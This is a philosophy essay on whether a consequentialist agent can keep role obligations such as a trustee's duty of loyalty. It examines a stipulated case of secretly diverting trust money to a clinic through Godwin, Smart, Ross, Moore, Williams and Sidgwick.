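# Can an Agent That Serves Only the General Good Keep the Obligations of a Role?

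## What a role obligation is and what the question asks

Role obligations are duties people have because they hold a position, such as trustee, judge, lawyer, soldier or parent. Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which right and wrong depend only on results. The two can conflict, because a role obligation will sometimes forbid the act that would do the most good.

Suppose a trustee looks after a fund for a single beneficiary. If she leaves the fund alone, it is worth 100 units of good to him. Her only other option is to divert a tenth of it to a clinic, and nobody would ever find out if she did. The beneficiary would lose 10 units and the clinic's patients would gain 25, so the total would rise from 100 to 115.

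The numbers are stipulated. Nobody can measure good in such units, and no real trustee could be so sure of her figures or of keeping her secret. But the stipulation rules out the easy replies, that the clinic might waste the money or that an auditor might notice, and leaves the hard question of whether the trustee still has any reason to keep the fund intact.

Under the Maine Legislature's *Duty of loyalty*, a section of that state's trust code, a trustee must administer the trust "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries". The law therefore bars her from using the money for the clinic, however deserving its patients. Whether she also has a moral duty to leave the money alone is a separate question, and it is the one in dispute.

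### The terms

A role is a position that some institution creates and that other people recognise. In *Morality and Institutional Role Obligations*, the legal philosopher Sophia Moreau counts as an institution any set of practices or customs that puts people in publicly recognised positions and so lets them stand in certain relationships. Families and the customs of hosts and guests both qualify, though neither has written rules. Many roles involve acting on behalf of a principal, a person or body whose instructions or interests the agent has undertaken to serve. In the example, the principal is the beneficiary, though lawyers use the word "principal" more narrowly.

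Some writers build more into the idea of a role obligation. Michael Hardimon's 1994 definition, quoted in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (Simmons 2012), describes a moral requirement that comes with a place in an institution. The role's purpose determines what the requirement demands, and the requirement's "normative force flows from the role". That last clause is too strong here, because it would settle the question by definition against anyone who thinks that all moral force comes from good results. The thinner definition, a duty that a person has because of a position and would not have without it, leaves open where the force comes from.

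Not every duty that people perform in a role is a role obligation. In Moreau's example, a professor helps a student to the exit during a library fire. She may think of this as helping her student, but she would owe the same help to a stranger, so her role supplies only the occasion. The same is true of the trustee who sees smoke coming from the beneficiary's house and rings him. Her duty about the fund, however, does come from her role. A bystander only has to leave the money alone, but the trustee may lawfully spend it and owes it to the beneficiary to spend it on him.

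Not every role obligation is a moral one, either. Moreau gives the example of a soldier's duty to wear a uniform, which does not look like a moral duty. Similarly, if the trust deed required the trustee to file her accounts in blue folders, using a green one would only break a rule of her office. Her duty to keep the fund for the beneficiary at least appears to be a moral duty, and only duties of that sort raise the problem.

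Philosophers have only recently begun to study social roles as one subject. Earlier work mostly treated professions such as law and medicine separately. Barber and Cordell (2023) still called the topic "wrongly neglected" in *An Overview of Social Roles and Their Ethics*, the opening chapter of a collection from Oxford University Press.

The other side of the conflict is the general good, meaning how well things go for everyone affected, counted impartially. The term leaves open whether this consists of happiness, satisfied preferences or something else. Pettit (2024) explains in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* that a theory that is consequentialist in this impartial sense gives every agent the same aim at all times. Some philosophers use "consequentialist" more broadly, to include theories that allow a kept promise to have extra value from the standpoint of the person who made it. Such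 a theory can tell the trustee to put her own trusteeship first, but it does so by giving up the impartial count.

The sole standard is the claim that the general good is the only thing that ultimately makes an act right or gives a reason for it. Its most direct form is act-consequentialism, the view that an act is right when no available alternative has better results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes the classic version as subtracting the bad for all from the good for all, then comparing the result with that of every other act open to the agent. For the trustee, diverting the fund yields 115 and leaving it alone yields 100, so act-consequentialism makes leaving it alone wrong. Rule-consequentialism applies the general good indirectly, counting an act as right when it accords with the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results.

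A deviation is an act that breaks a role obligation because the agent believes that breaking it serves the general good better than keeping it would. A trustee who steals the trust's money for a holiday is not deviating in this sense, because she acts for her own benefit, and any moral theory can easily condemn her.

The distinction between a standard and a decision method is also important in this debate. A standard determines what makes acts right, while a decision method is how an agent chooses, which may involve no thought of the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but golfers do not calculate forces before they swing. It also compares it to investing, where the test of a good investment is its total return, but an investor may do best by buying an index fund and thinking no more about it. Most consequentialists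 treat the general good as a standard in this way. Pettit quotes the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, who denied that any sound utilitarian expected a lover to kiss "with an eye to a common weal". So a trustee can accept the general good as her only standard and still spend her working week thinking only about bond yields and the beneficiary's school fees.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

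The problem comes from three claims, each of which has something going for it:

- The general good is the only standard of what anyone ought to do.
- Role obligations bind even when deviating would do more good.
- Cases occur in which deviating would do more good.

If the trustee's case is one of those in the last claim, the general good favours the clinic. If only the general good can make an act right, she ought to divert the money, but if her obligation still binds her, she ought not to. This contradiction arises only if the standard applies directly to each act, as in act-consequentialism. Rule-consequentialists hope to avoid it by denying that the standard applies this way.

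The claim that role obligations bind means that a slightly better total is not enough to override them. A large enough good still can, and hardly anyone would tell the trustee to guard her tenth while a city burned. Moreau treats some role obligations as *pro tanto*, which means that weightier considerations can override them but something remains owed afterwards, perhaps an explanation or some form of repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* gives the example of an agent who can give a friend x units of good or a stranger x + 1. If friendship has no further effects to count, a consequentialist must favour the stranger, and most people would not. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Duties of special relationship*, report that many deontologists, the philosophers who hold that some duties do not depend on total results, take the same view of promises.

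Philosophers also disagree about how a role binds. *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering* (Russell 2025) compares three models. On the balancing model, a role adds some reasons, which the agent weighs with all the others. On the shielding model, the role has its own moral code, which blocks every outside reason. On the filtering model, which Russell favors, the role blocks some outside reasons and lets others through. Role obligations can bind even on the balancing model, provided that the role's reasons have some weight beyond the good at stake in the case.

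The difficulty lies in that proviso. The legal ethicist David Luban, whom Russell treats as the clearest defender of balancing, asks whether the damage that breaking the obligation would do to the institution's mission outweighs the good it would do. In the trustee's case, the damage seems to be at most the beneficiary's 10 units, since nobody finds out, and the clinic's patients gain 25. Critics of Luban reply that such balancing makes roles pointless, because the person in the role ends up thinking as anyone else would.

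A real case gives the claim some support. In November 2007 Canada's nuclear safety regulator kept a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, shut because its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators. The reactor was one of a few facilities in the world that made medical isotopes, and hospitals began to run short. The regulator's president, Linda Keen, said that her office covered nuclear safety and that she had no authority to consider the isotope shortage. Parliament overruled her with emergency legislation. Russell assumes for the sake of argument that Parliament was right about the balance of risks, but still holds that Keen was right to refuse.

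Many readers will agree, but the case is less clear-cut than the trustee's. Parliament was ready to do the weighing that Keen declined to do, and its emergency law allowed a restart about four weeks after the shutdown, so her refusal did little harm to the general good. Russell concedes that the verdict might be different if lawmakers had been unable to act quickly. The trustee has no such body to step in, so if she leaves the fund alone, the patients go without help.

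It is hard to doubt that such cases occur, although an invented example cannot prove it. Some beneficiaries are rich, some clinics are poor, and money usually does more for people who have little of it. Someone who denies that such cases occur has to argue that honoring the trust always does at least as much good once every effect is counted, including effects on the trustee herself and on everyone who relies on trustees.

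The trustee's conflict also differs from the better-known one between a role and ordinary decency. In *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, Collins discusses a financial adviser who must steer clients into risky investments that do not serve them in order to pass probation. Collins argues that many such conflicts are only apparent, because the adviser's role, taken broadly enough, already includes a duty to challenge the bad instruction. This does not help the trustee, because her instructions are not bad. Looking after one person's money honestly is decent, and the only objection to it here is that something else would do more good.

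### What "coherent" can mean

People who ask whether an agent that serves only the general good can coherently keep the obligations of a role could be asking any of three questions, and an argument that settles one may not settle the others.

They may be asking whether the agent's beliefs are consistent, which is the easiest demand to meet. If the trustee does most good over her career by becoming someone who never diverts money, then she ought to become that person, even though she will act wrongly by her own standard whenever diverting money would do more good. Her beliefs are consistent, though this sounds odd. Richard Arneson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes on the parallel case of friendship, finds no "paradox or inconsistency" in the idea that a person ought sometimes to form a disposition to do wrong.

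Or they may be asking whether the agent can keep the obligation while knowing its justification. Here the trustee has the clinic's letter on her desk. She remembers that she adopted her rule to serve the general good, and she can see that favoring the clinic would serve it better this time. Having consistent beliefs is not enough for her to know how to go on keeping the rule. Hooker raises a related difficulty in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*. He says that consequentialists have good reason to recommend a decision method dominated by rules, but that it can be problematic to do so while denying rules any part in the standard of rightness.

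The remaining question is whether the agent acts dependably, whatever her reasons, so that a beneficiary could safely leave her in charge. A trustee who diverts money whenever she calculates that this would do more good may have consistent beliefs and understand them fully, but she should not be a trustee. Another trustee has never wondered why trusts exist and would never misuse the fund. He is thoroughly dependable, but only because he has never thought about the justification for trusts while tempted to break one.

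### When a defence begs the question

Many defences of role obligations appeal to something the agent would lose or damage by deviating. Some of these defences beg the question, because the loss or damage counts against deviating only if deviating is already assumed to be wrong. The fault can be hard to spot because the premise rarely repeats the conclusion word for word. The test is whether anyone would have a reason to accept the premise without first accepting the conclusion.

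To test whether a consideration belongs in the argument, we can suppose that deviating is right and ask whether the consideration still counts against it. The objection that diverting the tenth would misuse the fund fails, because if sending the money to the clinic is right, it isn't a misuse. The objection that the beneficiary will be 10 units worse off passes, because that is true whether or not the diversion is right. A consideration that passes must still be weighed, and this one is already in the sum, where 25 outweighs it.

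An appeal to ownership is harder to classify. The trustee legally holds the money for the beneficiary, whatever the trustee ought to do with it. Whether that fact counts against the clinic, beyond the 10 units, depends on who makes the appeal. Someone who thinks property matters in its own right may have independent grounds for that view, and if so doesn't beg the question, but they have given up the general good as the sole standard. Someone who accepts that standard has to show what good it does to respect ownership in this case, where nobody will know.

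A defence that fails the test gives its conclusion no support, though the conclusion may still be true. Critics of role obligations can make the same mistake. A critic who tells the trustee that her duty has no force here because only the general good has force is restating the sole standard, which is one of the three claims in dispute.

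## The argument that the role must give way

The case for diverting the money has six steps:

1. The general good is the only thing that ultimately makes an act right or gives a reason for it.
2. If so, an agent ought on each occasion to do whichever available act does the most good, however small the margin.
3. On some occasions, breaking a role obligation would do more good than any way of keeping it, with every effect counted.
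4. So on those occasions the person in the role ought to break the obligation.
5. An obligation that someone ought to break whenever breaking it would do more good gives her no reason beyond the good that keeping it does.
6. So role obligations give no reasons of their own, and a role never really binds anyone.

Steps 4 and 6 follow from the others, so a defender of the role has to reject 1, 2, 3 or 5.

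Several replies challenge step 3. Someone who says that deviating sets a bad example, or damages the trustee's self-respect, is adding a loss to the sum in the hope of reversing the result. Rule-consequentialists reject step 2 because they use the general good to judge rules, not single acts. So does anyone who says, as John Rawls did of promising, that the general good justifies having a practice but does not license people inside it to break its rules. A trustee also rejects step 2 if she treats her principal's instructions as pre-emptive reasons, which replace some of her other reasons. An appeal to trust can challenge step 3 by adding the value of being trusted to the sum, or step 2 by holding the trustee to an earlier commitment. Philosophers who think that role obligations rest on something besides the general good reject step 1.

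The reply that the trustee's judgement is fallible does not refute any step of the argument, because it affects only how she should make decisions. She may be so bad at recognising the occasions described in step 3 that she would do best never to look for them.

Step 5 is also open to question. A defender of the general good can say that roles do change what people ought to do, because others make plans around them and suffer when those plans fail, so the trustee has an obligation of a sort. But the sum already includes the beneficiary's 10 units, and an obligation that gives way to any larger benefit is much weaker than what most people mean when they say that a role binds someone.

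### Godwin on the fire and on promises

William Godwin, the founder of philosophical anarchism, gave a famous early version of this argument in *An Enquiry concerning Political Justice* (1793). He imagined that the palace of Archbishop Fénelon is on fire and a rescuer has time to save only the archbishop or his chambermaid. Fénelon is about to write *Telemachus*, a book that Godwin credited with curing thousands of readers of error and vice. Godwin concluded that the rescuer should save Fénelon, and that the chambermaid herself ought to choose to die in his place. He held that this would be true even if she were the rescuer's wife or mother. "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'", he asked, that could overturn the truth about which life is worth more?

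Being someone's son is a role on the broad definition, so Godwin was asking the rescuer to break a role obligation. He considered the objection that the mother bore and nursed her son, and replied that a kindness earns esteem because it shows a kind character, which it does equally whoever receives it. If every man could rightly prefer his own benefactor, he argued, one benefactor would have to be both better and worse than another.

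The contradiction arises only if putting someone first means ranking her as the better person. A son who pulls his mother out of the fire may know that Fénelon is more useful to the world. He thinks that her being his mother gives him a reason to save her that a stranger would not have. Godwin excluded reasons of that kind from the start, so his reply assumes step 1 rather than supporting it.

Godwin applied the same thinking to property. He argued that a rich man must treat his wealth as a trust and spend it wherever it does most good, and Godwin said he held his own person "as a trust in behalf of mankind". A trustee who believed this would hold the fund under two trusts, one for the beneficiary and one for everybody, and the one for everybody would prevail whenever they conflicted.

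His 1793 chapter on promises is closer still to her case. Godwin argued that whatever a person has promised is right, wrong or indifferent. If it is right, he ought to do it anyway, and if it is wrong, promising cannot make it right. Hardly anything is truly indifferent, so a promise almost never changes what he ought to do. Godwin imagined someone who promises money to a good cause and then, before paying, comes across a better one. He held that the money should go to the better cause.

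The natural objection is that people rely on promises. Godwin answered that the reason to act is then the reliance, rather than the promise. Suppose he arranges to meet a ship's captain at the Royal Exchange, and the captain puts aside other business to come. Godwin should turn up, because the captain would otherwise waste his day. But he would have just as much reason to turn up if he had promised nothing and had heard of the captain's plans from someone else, provided his absence would cause the same inconvenience. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks promises bind only because people rely on them, but it has less force against someone who thinks the captain could complain of a broken promise in the first case and only of bad luck in the second.

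Godwin revised the book twice in the 1790s. In the later version of *Of Promises* he still called promises an evil, though sometimes a necessary one, like an amputation that stops gangrene. He also allowed that they can create obligations of the most serious kind. If a buyer promises £500 for a book and the author spends months producing it, the buyer can rarely justify refusing to pay because he has found a better use for the money. Yet Godwin held that a person should break any engagement that materially obstructs his usefulness, unless breaking it would greatly encroach on someone else's sphere. He even thought a man might have a duty to relieve a neighbour's distress with money he owed his creditors.

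The trustee could quote that passage to the beneficiary, although Godwin also required a "great and eminent" balance of good before violating someone's property. He did not say whether 25 against 10 would be enough. But his reason for respecting property was that doing so usually produces more happiness, and that reason no longer applies when violating it would produce more, even by a small margin.

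The fire case made Godwin notorious. The revised *Of Justice* replaces the chambermaid with a valet and the mother with a father or brother, but reaches the same verdict. It also says that people should ordinarily provide for their families before strangers, as the 1793 text already did. His main concession came in a pamphlet of 1801, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) describes as answering his critics and confessing to errors. He accepted that domestic affections are inseparable from human nature and compatible with justice, and that in most cases people should act from much the same motives as ordinary morality recommends. Someone who loves his family has many chances to make them happy, and may become readier to help strangers too.

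Godwin changed his mind about motives but said he saw no reason to alter his principle of justice. In modern terms, he revised the decision method and kept the standard. A Godwinian trustee could therefore feel sincere loyalty to her beneficiary and still be wrong to leave the fund alone.

### Smart's desert island

The fire case involves love and grief as well as duty. J. J. C. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, discussed a less emotional case in defence of act-consequentialism, which he called extreme utilitarianism. A man dying on a desert island asks his friend to give his fortune to a jockey club. The friend promises, and is later rescued and has control of the fortune. A hospital could do more good with the money, and nobody else knows about the promise. Smart held that the friend ought to give the money to the hospital.

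Smart accepted that breaking the promise would do some harm. It would slightly weaken the friend's habit of keeping promises. Whenever anyone asked what the dying man had wanted, the friend would also have to lie and say that the man had wanted the hospital to have the money, which an honest person would find uncomfortable. Smart was even "pretty sure" that in practice he would keep the promise himself, but he took this to show something about his habits and nothing about what he ought to do.

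The trustee's honesty and peace of mind would suffer similar damage, perhaps worse, because she might have to falsify her accounts every year. But diverting the money does 15 units more good than leaving it alone, so the damage would change the answer only if it exceeded 15 units. If the difference were smaller, the damage could easily exceed it. Smart also discussed a man who secretly and illegally waters his flowers during a drought and gives them anonymously to a home for old ladies. Smart thought the strain of keeping the secret might do about as much harm as the flowers did good, and he left the question open.

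Smart said that for a consequentialist, the damage to general faith in promises will normally decide whether to keep one. When a breach would be public, he and a firm believer in promises therefore usually give the same advice, and we can't tell from their agreement whose reasons are right. Because the desert island promise is secret, breaking it would not damage that faith, so anyone who still thinks the friend must pay the jockey club needs another reason.

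Secrecy also bears on the old question "What if everyone did that?", which has two forms, a distinction Smart took from the philosopher A. K. Stout. The causal form is a warning that other people will actually copy the act, but they cannot copy a secret act. The hypothetical form is about what would happen if everyone acted this way, whether or not anyone will. Secrecy does not change the answer to the hypothetical question, but that answer is irrelevant to a consequentialist who judges each act by its own results. Someone who raises the hypothetical question against the trustee has rejected step 2.

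However, none of the six steps refers to secrecy. On Smart's theory, a public breach would also be right if it did enough good to outweigh the loss of confidence. Secrecy only makes a modest gain more likely to be enough.

Smart thought that if a note in a bottle washed ashore and revealed what the friend had promised, it would be rational for other people to condemn or punish him, even though he had done the right thing. Condemning someone has results of its own, and condemning promise-breakers helps to keep promises reliable. It can also be right to praise someone who did the wrong thing. In Smart's other example, a man near Berchtesgaden in 1938 dives into the water without stopping to think and saves a drowning person, who turns out to be Hitler. The rescue was wrong because of its results, but people should still praise the rescuer, because it is good to have people who are quick to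 save others.

This is consistent, but it means that if the trustee's secret came out, a judge who shared her moral theory could believe she had done exactly what she ought to have done and still have good reason to remove her and denounce her in public. She could not complain, since she would do the same in his place. Smart proposed using "right" for the most rational act and "good" to praise the motive behind it. That would make the judge's position easier to state, but it would not help him explain to the trustee why she deserved punishment, beyond its usefulness as a warning.

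### Ross's opposite verdict

W. D. Ross had rejected this way of thinking a generation earlier. His main target was G. E. Moore, who held that right acts are those that produce the most good. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) replied that Moore's theory treats other people only as possible beneficiaries of our actions. They can also be people we have made promises to, or our creditors, parents or friends. Each of these relations creates its own duty, which is also an answer to Godwin's question about the word "my".

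Ross called these *prima facie* duties, though he apologised for the phrase because it suggests a mere appearance. He meant a real feature of an act that would make the act a duty if nothing else morally important were involved. When two such duties conflict, the agent has to judge which is weightier in the circumstances, and Ross did not think any formula could do this for her. He counted as a promise any conduct by which someone deliberately leads another person to count on him, so a trustee who accepts a trust has surely made one.

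To isolate the promise's moral weight, Ross supposed that keeping it would bring A 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would bring 1,001 units to B, who has been promised nothing. All other effects are equal. On Moore's theory, one should break the promise because doing so produces one more unit of good. Ross thought that only a much greater difference could justify breaking it. He held the same view about cases where both benefits would go to A, so someone who has promised A a particular service may not replace it with another that is better by one unit.

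Ross thought it could be right to break a promise, for example by missing a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident. Even then, he held, the promise keeps some of its force. The person who breaks it should feel some compunction, though not shame, and should try to make it up to the other party. On Smart's view, by contrast, once the hospital has the money, the friend need do nothing more about the dead man's wishes unless some further act would do good.

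What Ross would have said about the jockey club is less certain. He thought breaking a promise required that the promise be comparatively trivial and the good achieved very great, and Smart gave no figures. If the money would save many lives, Ross too might have sent it to the hospital. The trustee's case is hard for a similar reason. The clinic's patients gain two and a half times what the beneficiary loses, a much wider margin than 1,001 against 1,000. But Ross ranked promises among the most stringent duties and thought that we should not in general steal from one person to give alms to another. Both points favour leaving the fund alone, though he would have called the verdict a matter of judgement.

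Ross and Smart can agree on all the facts. Ross can grant that the hospital would do more good, that nobody will find out and that public confidence will not suffer. He even suspected that utilitarians exaggerate how much one broken promise weakens confidence. He imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has promised the other something he can still do before he dies. Whether he keeps the promise cannot affect anyone's confidence in promises afterwards. Ross thought the duty plainly remains, whereas Smart would have to say that whether it remains depends entirely on how much good keeping the promise would do in the time left.

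The dispute is therefore about step 1, and neither man gives much support for his side. Ross said that a promise creates a claim as self-evidently as anything could, but admitted that he could not prove this to someone who did not see it. He treated the considered convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics. Smart distrusted those convictions because he thought ordinary moral opinion contains superstition and confusion. He asked what good reason could remain for keeping a rule once breaking it was known to do more good. Ross's answer was that the man had promised, and only someone who already accepts that all reasons come from results has to reject it. Smart could reply that people feel bound by promises because that habit has good results, which would give some people grounds to doubt the feeling but would not show that it is mistaken.

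### Whether such cases occur

Step 3 says that deviating from the role sometimes does more good. People who deny this often mean only that such cases are rare or hard to recognise, and neither claim removes the problem.

Defenders of the argument disagree about how often a role must give way. Godwin thought that needs urgent enough to override family duties would "perpetually occur". Smart thought that once we count the less obvious effects of breaking a useful rule, we will rarely conclude that we should break it. The difference matters a great deal to a beneficiary choosing a trustee, but the argument applies either way. If a trustee makes 1,000 decisions in her career and deviating from her role's duties would do more good in only one of them, she ought to deviate in that one. This contradicts the claim that her role binds her even when deviating would do more good.

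The cases may also be hard to recognise, which Smart attributed to haste and bias. An unhappily married man considering divorce will probably exaggerate his own misery and underestimate the harm to his children, so he may do better to trust the ordinary rule. The trustee might similarly be too fond of the clinic. Suppose that diverting the money will gain the clinic's patients either 25 units or nothing, and will cost the beneficiary 10 in any case. Diverting it then has the better expected result only if the chance of success is above 40 per cent. If trustees who feel sure of such schemes are right three times in ten, she should leave the fund alone, however sure she feels. But this is advice about evidence, and it would change if trustees were right six times in ten. Her ignorance also doesn't alter what would in fact do most good. Smart compared moral rules to a sailor's almanac that is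 nearly always right, but he thought it irrational to keep to the rule after a calculation that one has good reason to trust.

The conflict would disappear only if breaching the role's obligations could never serve the general good better than keeping them. Counting a breach as so bad in itself that no gain could outweigh it would guarantee this by definition. But that would beg the question, because a secret breach can leave people better off overall.

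The other way is to argue from the facts. Ross considered a utilitarian who says that the case of 1,000 units against 1,001 never arises, because keeping a promise strengthens general confidence by some amount, *x*, and breaking it weakens confidence by some amount, *y*. Keeping the promise then yields 1,000 + *x* and breaking it yields 1,001 − *y*, so keeping it does more good whenever *x* and *y* together exceed 1. In reply, Ross supposed that breaking the promise directly produces 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*. Subtracting *y* for the lost confidence leaves 1,000 + *x* + *z*, which is *z* more than keeping the promise yields, and *z* can be as small as we like.

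The same reasoning applies to the trustee. If the effects on confidence came to 20 units in all, leaving the fund alone would be 5 units better than diverting the money. But if the clinic's patients stood to gain 31 units instead of 25, diverting it would be 1 unit better.

This shows that no fixed side effect can rule such cases out, but not that any real trustee has ever been in one. Nobody can prove that one has, because the effects of an act continue indefinitely. Ross made a similar point about the utilitarians' claim that right acts always have the best results, which would need an enquiry that nobody had ever carried out and nobody could finish. Still, the argument for deviating requires only one such case, while denying it requires every trust ever made to have been worth keeping to the letter, although the people who drafted them could not foresee what else the money might do.

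Anyone who denies that the role must give way would have to find some harm from breaching it that grows as fast as the good the breach would do. Lost confidence does not obviously grow this way, since people tend to forgive a breach that saved many lives more readily than one that saved a little money.

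## Whether deviating sets a bad example

If the trustee sends part of the fund to the clinic, other trustees may hear of it, feel freer to dip into the funds they look after, and do harm. Anyone who judges acts by the general good has to count that harm against her act. The example effect is the difference a deviation makes to the general good by changing what other people later do. Appealing to it is a natural first reply for a consequentialist who wants to keep the role's obligations.

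### Moore's argument

G. E. Moore gave a classic statement of the reply in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He accepted that breaking a generally useful rule is sometimes the best thing to do. His main argument for never breaking one was that nobody can tell when, but he added a second that applies even to someone who can. He thought that her example, if it had any effect, would encourage harmful breaches, because onlookers would mostly notice how much her act looked like a crime and pay little attention to the circumstances that justified it.

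This could happen with the trustee. A colleague hears that she moved a tenth of a client's fund to a clinic. He doesn't know what the money was worth to the beneficiary or to the patients, and he can't check her estimates. He learns only that a respectable trustee took money from a fund for a good cause and thought she was entitled to, and he may decide that he can do the same for a good cause of his own.

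Moore thought the example also affects the person who sets it. Someone who has once approved of a generally wrong act will approve of it more readily the next time, when the excuse is missing. The effect is on the trustee's own later conduct, not on other people, so secrecy does not remove it. If the diversion gave her a 50% chance of making one later diversion that did 30 units of harm, the expected loss would be 15 units, as much as the first diversion gained.

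Moore, like Smart after him, thought society may do well to punish someone whose act was right, even if nobody was likely to copy it. He reasoned that sanctions influence people much more than examples do, so letting one person off will almost certainly encourage others.

Moore recommended conformity without exception only for rules that are both generally useful and generally practised. If a different rule would clearly be better than the existing custom, an example that helps break down the custom does good. If trustees customarily favoured sons over daughters, a trustee who openly refused to do so would set a good example by Moore's reasoning. Whether the appeal to example supports keeping a role's rule therefore depends on what breaking the rule leads other people to do.

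### Accurate and inaccurate imitation

Suppose first that onlookers copy the trustee accurately, diverting money from the funds they manage only when this does more good than leaving it alone, with every effect counted. Each diversion then adds to the general good, so her example is a good one. Someone who still calls it a bad example must be assuming that the imitators act wrongly despite the better results, which is the point in dispute.

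Now suppose that they copy her inaccurately and divert money when it does more harm than good. This harm is real whether or not she was right to act, so it can count against her without circularity. But it occurs only if people find out what she did and misunderstand it.

Bernard Williams makes the same point about what he calls the precedent effect in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). Suppose an act would be best except that it will encourage other people to do things that are not best. Their situation must differ from the agent's in some way that matters, since otherwise they would do best by copying her. They are therefore confused to treat her act as a precedent, so the effect can count against an act only if somebody is confused.

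Williams still thought the effect mattered. He said that social effects are usually confused in this way, and that a realistic calculation has to follow how people actually respond. Once someone has done something, others tend to feel that they may do it too, even though this does not follow. How strongly they feel it depends on things like how public the act was and who did it. Williams mentioned Sir Thomas More, Henry VIII's former Lord Chancellor, as a man who took these considerations seriously.

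The effect of setting an example did not matter much in Williams's own two cases. Jim, a traveller in South America, can save the rest of a group of captives by shooting one of them himself. George, an unemployed chemist, is deciding whether to take a job in weapons research. Williams thought Jim's situation was too extraordinary for anyone to copy. He thought George's position was not public enough, and that other people had probably already made up their minds about such work. A trustee's position is more public than George's, and a judge's is more public still. So the argument about setting a bad example is stronger for people who hold an office than for people acting privately, as long as the breach becomes known.

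Suppose two other trustees hear of the diversion and copy it. A justified copy does 15 units of good, like the original, and a mistaken copy does 30 units of harm.

| What happens | Calculation | Change in the general good |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies are justified | 15 + 15 + 15 | +45 |
| One copy is justified | 15 + 15 − 30 | 0 |
| Neither copy is justified | 15 − 30 − 30 | −45 |
| Nobody finds out | 15 | +15 |

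If each copy has a probability *q* of being justified, the expected total is 15 + 2 × (15*q* − 30(1 − *q*)), or 90*q* − 45, which is positive when *q* is more than a half. With ten imitators, *q* must be above about 63 per cent. As the number of imitators grows, the threshold approaches two-thirds, the probability at which the average copy does neither good nor harm.

Moore's claim that an exceptional right act generally encourages wrong ones amounts to saying that *q* is low. He may well have been right, but he supported the claim only with a plausible account of what catches people's attention. The calculation should also include only imitators who would otherwise have left their funds alone. An embezzler who would have stolen anyway does not add to the harm her example caused, even if he cites the clinic when he is caught.

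The harm from mistaken copies, like the harm from lost confidence, does not grow just because the good at stake grows. If the clinic's patients stood to gain 85 units instead of 25, the total would be 15 units better even with two mistaken copies.

### Damage to the practice

A related argument appeals to the effect on the whole practice of promising, rather than on a few imitators. W. A. Pickard-Cambridge used it in a series of articles against Ross, who quoted and answered him in *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, a chapter of *Foundations of Ethics* (1939).

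Pickard-Cambridge listed four losses from breaking a promise. The other party loses the promised benefit and is also disappointed. The promiser's reputation suffers, which reduces his power to do good with other people's help. And society loses some confidence that people will keep their promises. In the trustee's case, the beneficiary's lost benefit is already counted as his 10 units. The other three depend on somebody finding out.

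Ross had suggested that one breach does little to weaken general confidence. Pickard-Cambridge replied that Ross was imagining a single breach in a society that still condemned breaches. He thought we should ask what would happen if people stopped condemning them and a breach could appear in public "with no halter round its neck". Many people would then imitate it, he said, and credit would collapse within six months.

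Ross answered that this confuses two questions. He agreed that the general good justifies public opinion in condemning people who break promises, but whether a particular breach is wrong because of its results is a separate question. A consequentialist who is tempted to break a promise may consider the effects of everyone excusing such breaches only to the extent that his own breach is likely to bring that about, and usually it isn't. Ross thought people would excuse the breach only where public opinion against breaking promises was already weak.

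He added that a flagrant breach often has the opposite effect. He thought Germany's violation of Belgian neutrality in 1914 strengthened impartial observers' belief that states ought to keep treaties. If the trustee's exposure and disgrace frightened one colleague out of a mistaken diversion, the effect of her example would be a gain of 30 units, and the total would rise to 45 before we counted the downsides of punishing her. A consequentialist would have to count that gain, even though it would be an odd reason for diverting the money.

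Ross was right about the trustee's own decision, but a court deciding whether to excuse her can sensibly ask Pickard-Cambridge's question. A court's rulings are public and authoritative, so if it accepts her defence, every trustee learns that the defence is available. The harm from trustees who mistakenly copy her could then be very large, so it may be better for the general good if the court never accepts the defence.

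Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, found the same pattern in ordinary opinion about rebellion. People think that rebellions are sometimes morally necessary, but also that governments should always resist them and severely punish the ringleaders of failed ones, since otherwise people would rebel without good enough cause. On this view, a government may be right to punish someone who was right to rebel. Similarly, the damage that breaches do to the practice of trusteeship can justify enforcing trusts strictly without showing that every trustee ought to comply.

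Ross also described a case that none of Pickard-Cambridge's four losses can explain. A dying man, A, hands property to B, who promises to pass it on to C. C knows nothing about the promise, and B believes that the dead know nothing of what the living do. Nobody will be disappointed, and if B keeps quiet, nobody will lose confidence in promises or in him. On Pickard-Cambridge's theory, B should work out who would make the best use of the property, even if that person is B himself. Ross thought honest people would call this an outrageous breach of trust.

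This case is closer to the trustee's position than Smart's desert-island promise is, because a particular person is meant to receive the property. As in Smart's case, anyone who thinks the promise still binds needs a reason other than the fear of setting a bad example.

### What if everyone did the same?

Pickard-Cambridge was in effect asking "What if everyone did that?" in its hypothetical form, but a consequentialist can use only the causal form. Smart illustrated the difference with voting. Someone who uses the hypothetical form may say that staying at home is wrong because the results would be bad if everybody did it, and he will keep this objection even if he learns that his staying at home has no effect on whether others vote. Someone who uses the causal form will drop the objection once he learns this.

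The results of a thousand other diversions are not results of the trustee's own act unless she brings them about. Sidgwick illustrated this by noting that an army marching across a bridge might break it, but nobody would say that a single traveller who crosses tends to destroy it.

Sidgwick also considered Immanuel Kant's principle that a person should act only on a maxim, or personal rule, that she could will to be a universal law. He thought the maxim could include the belief that few people will imitate the act. Otherwise, he pointed out, the principle would condemn celibacy, since universal celibacy would be a catastrophe. Common sense allows people to stay single because there is no danger that everybody will. By the same reasoning, the trustee's maxim could be to divert money when this does more good and hardly anyone else will do the same.

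The trustee's decision is more complicated when others reason as she does. Suppose that the clinic writes to ten trustees, each of whom looks after a fund like hers, but can use only one gift. The first gift brings its patients 25 units and the rest bring nothing, while each diversion leaves a beneficiary 10 units worse off. The general good rises by 15 if one trustee gives, but falls by 75 if all ten do. If she knows that the other nine will reason as she does, she cannot assume that hers will be the only gift, even though she has no influence over them.

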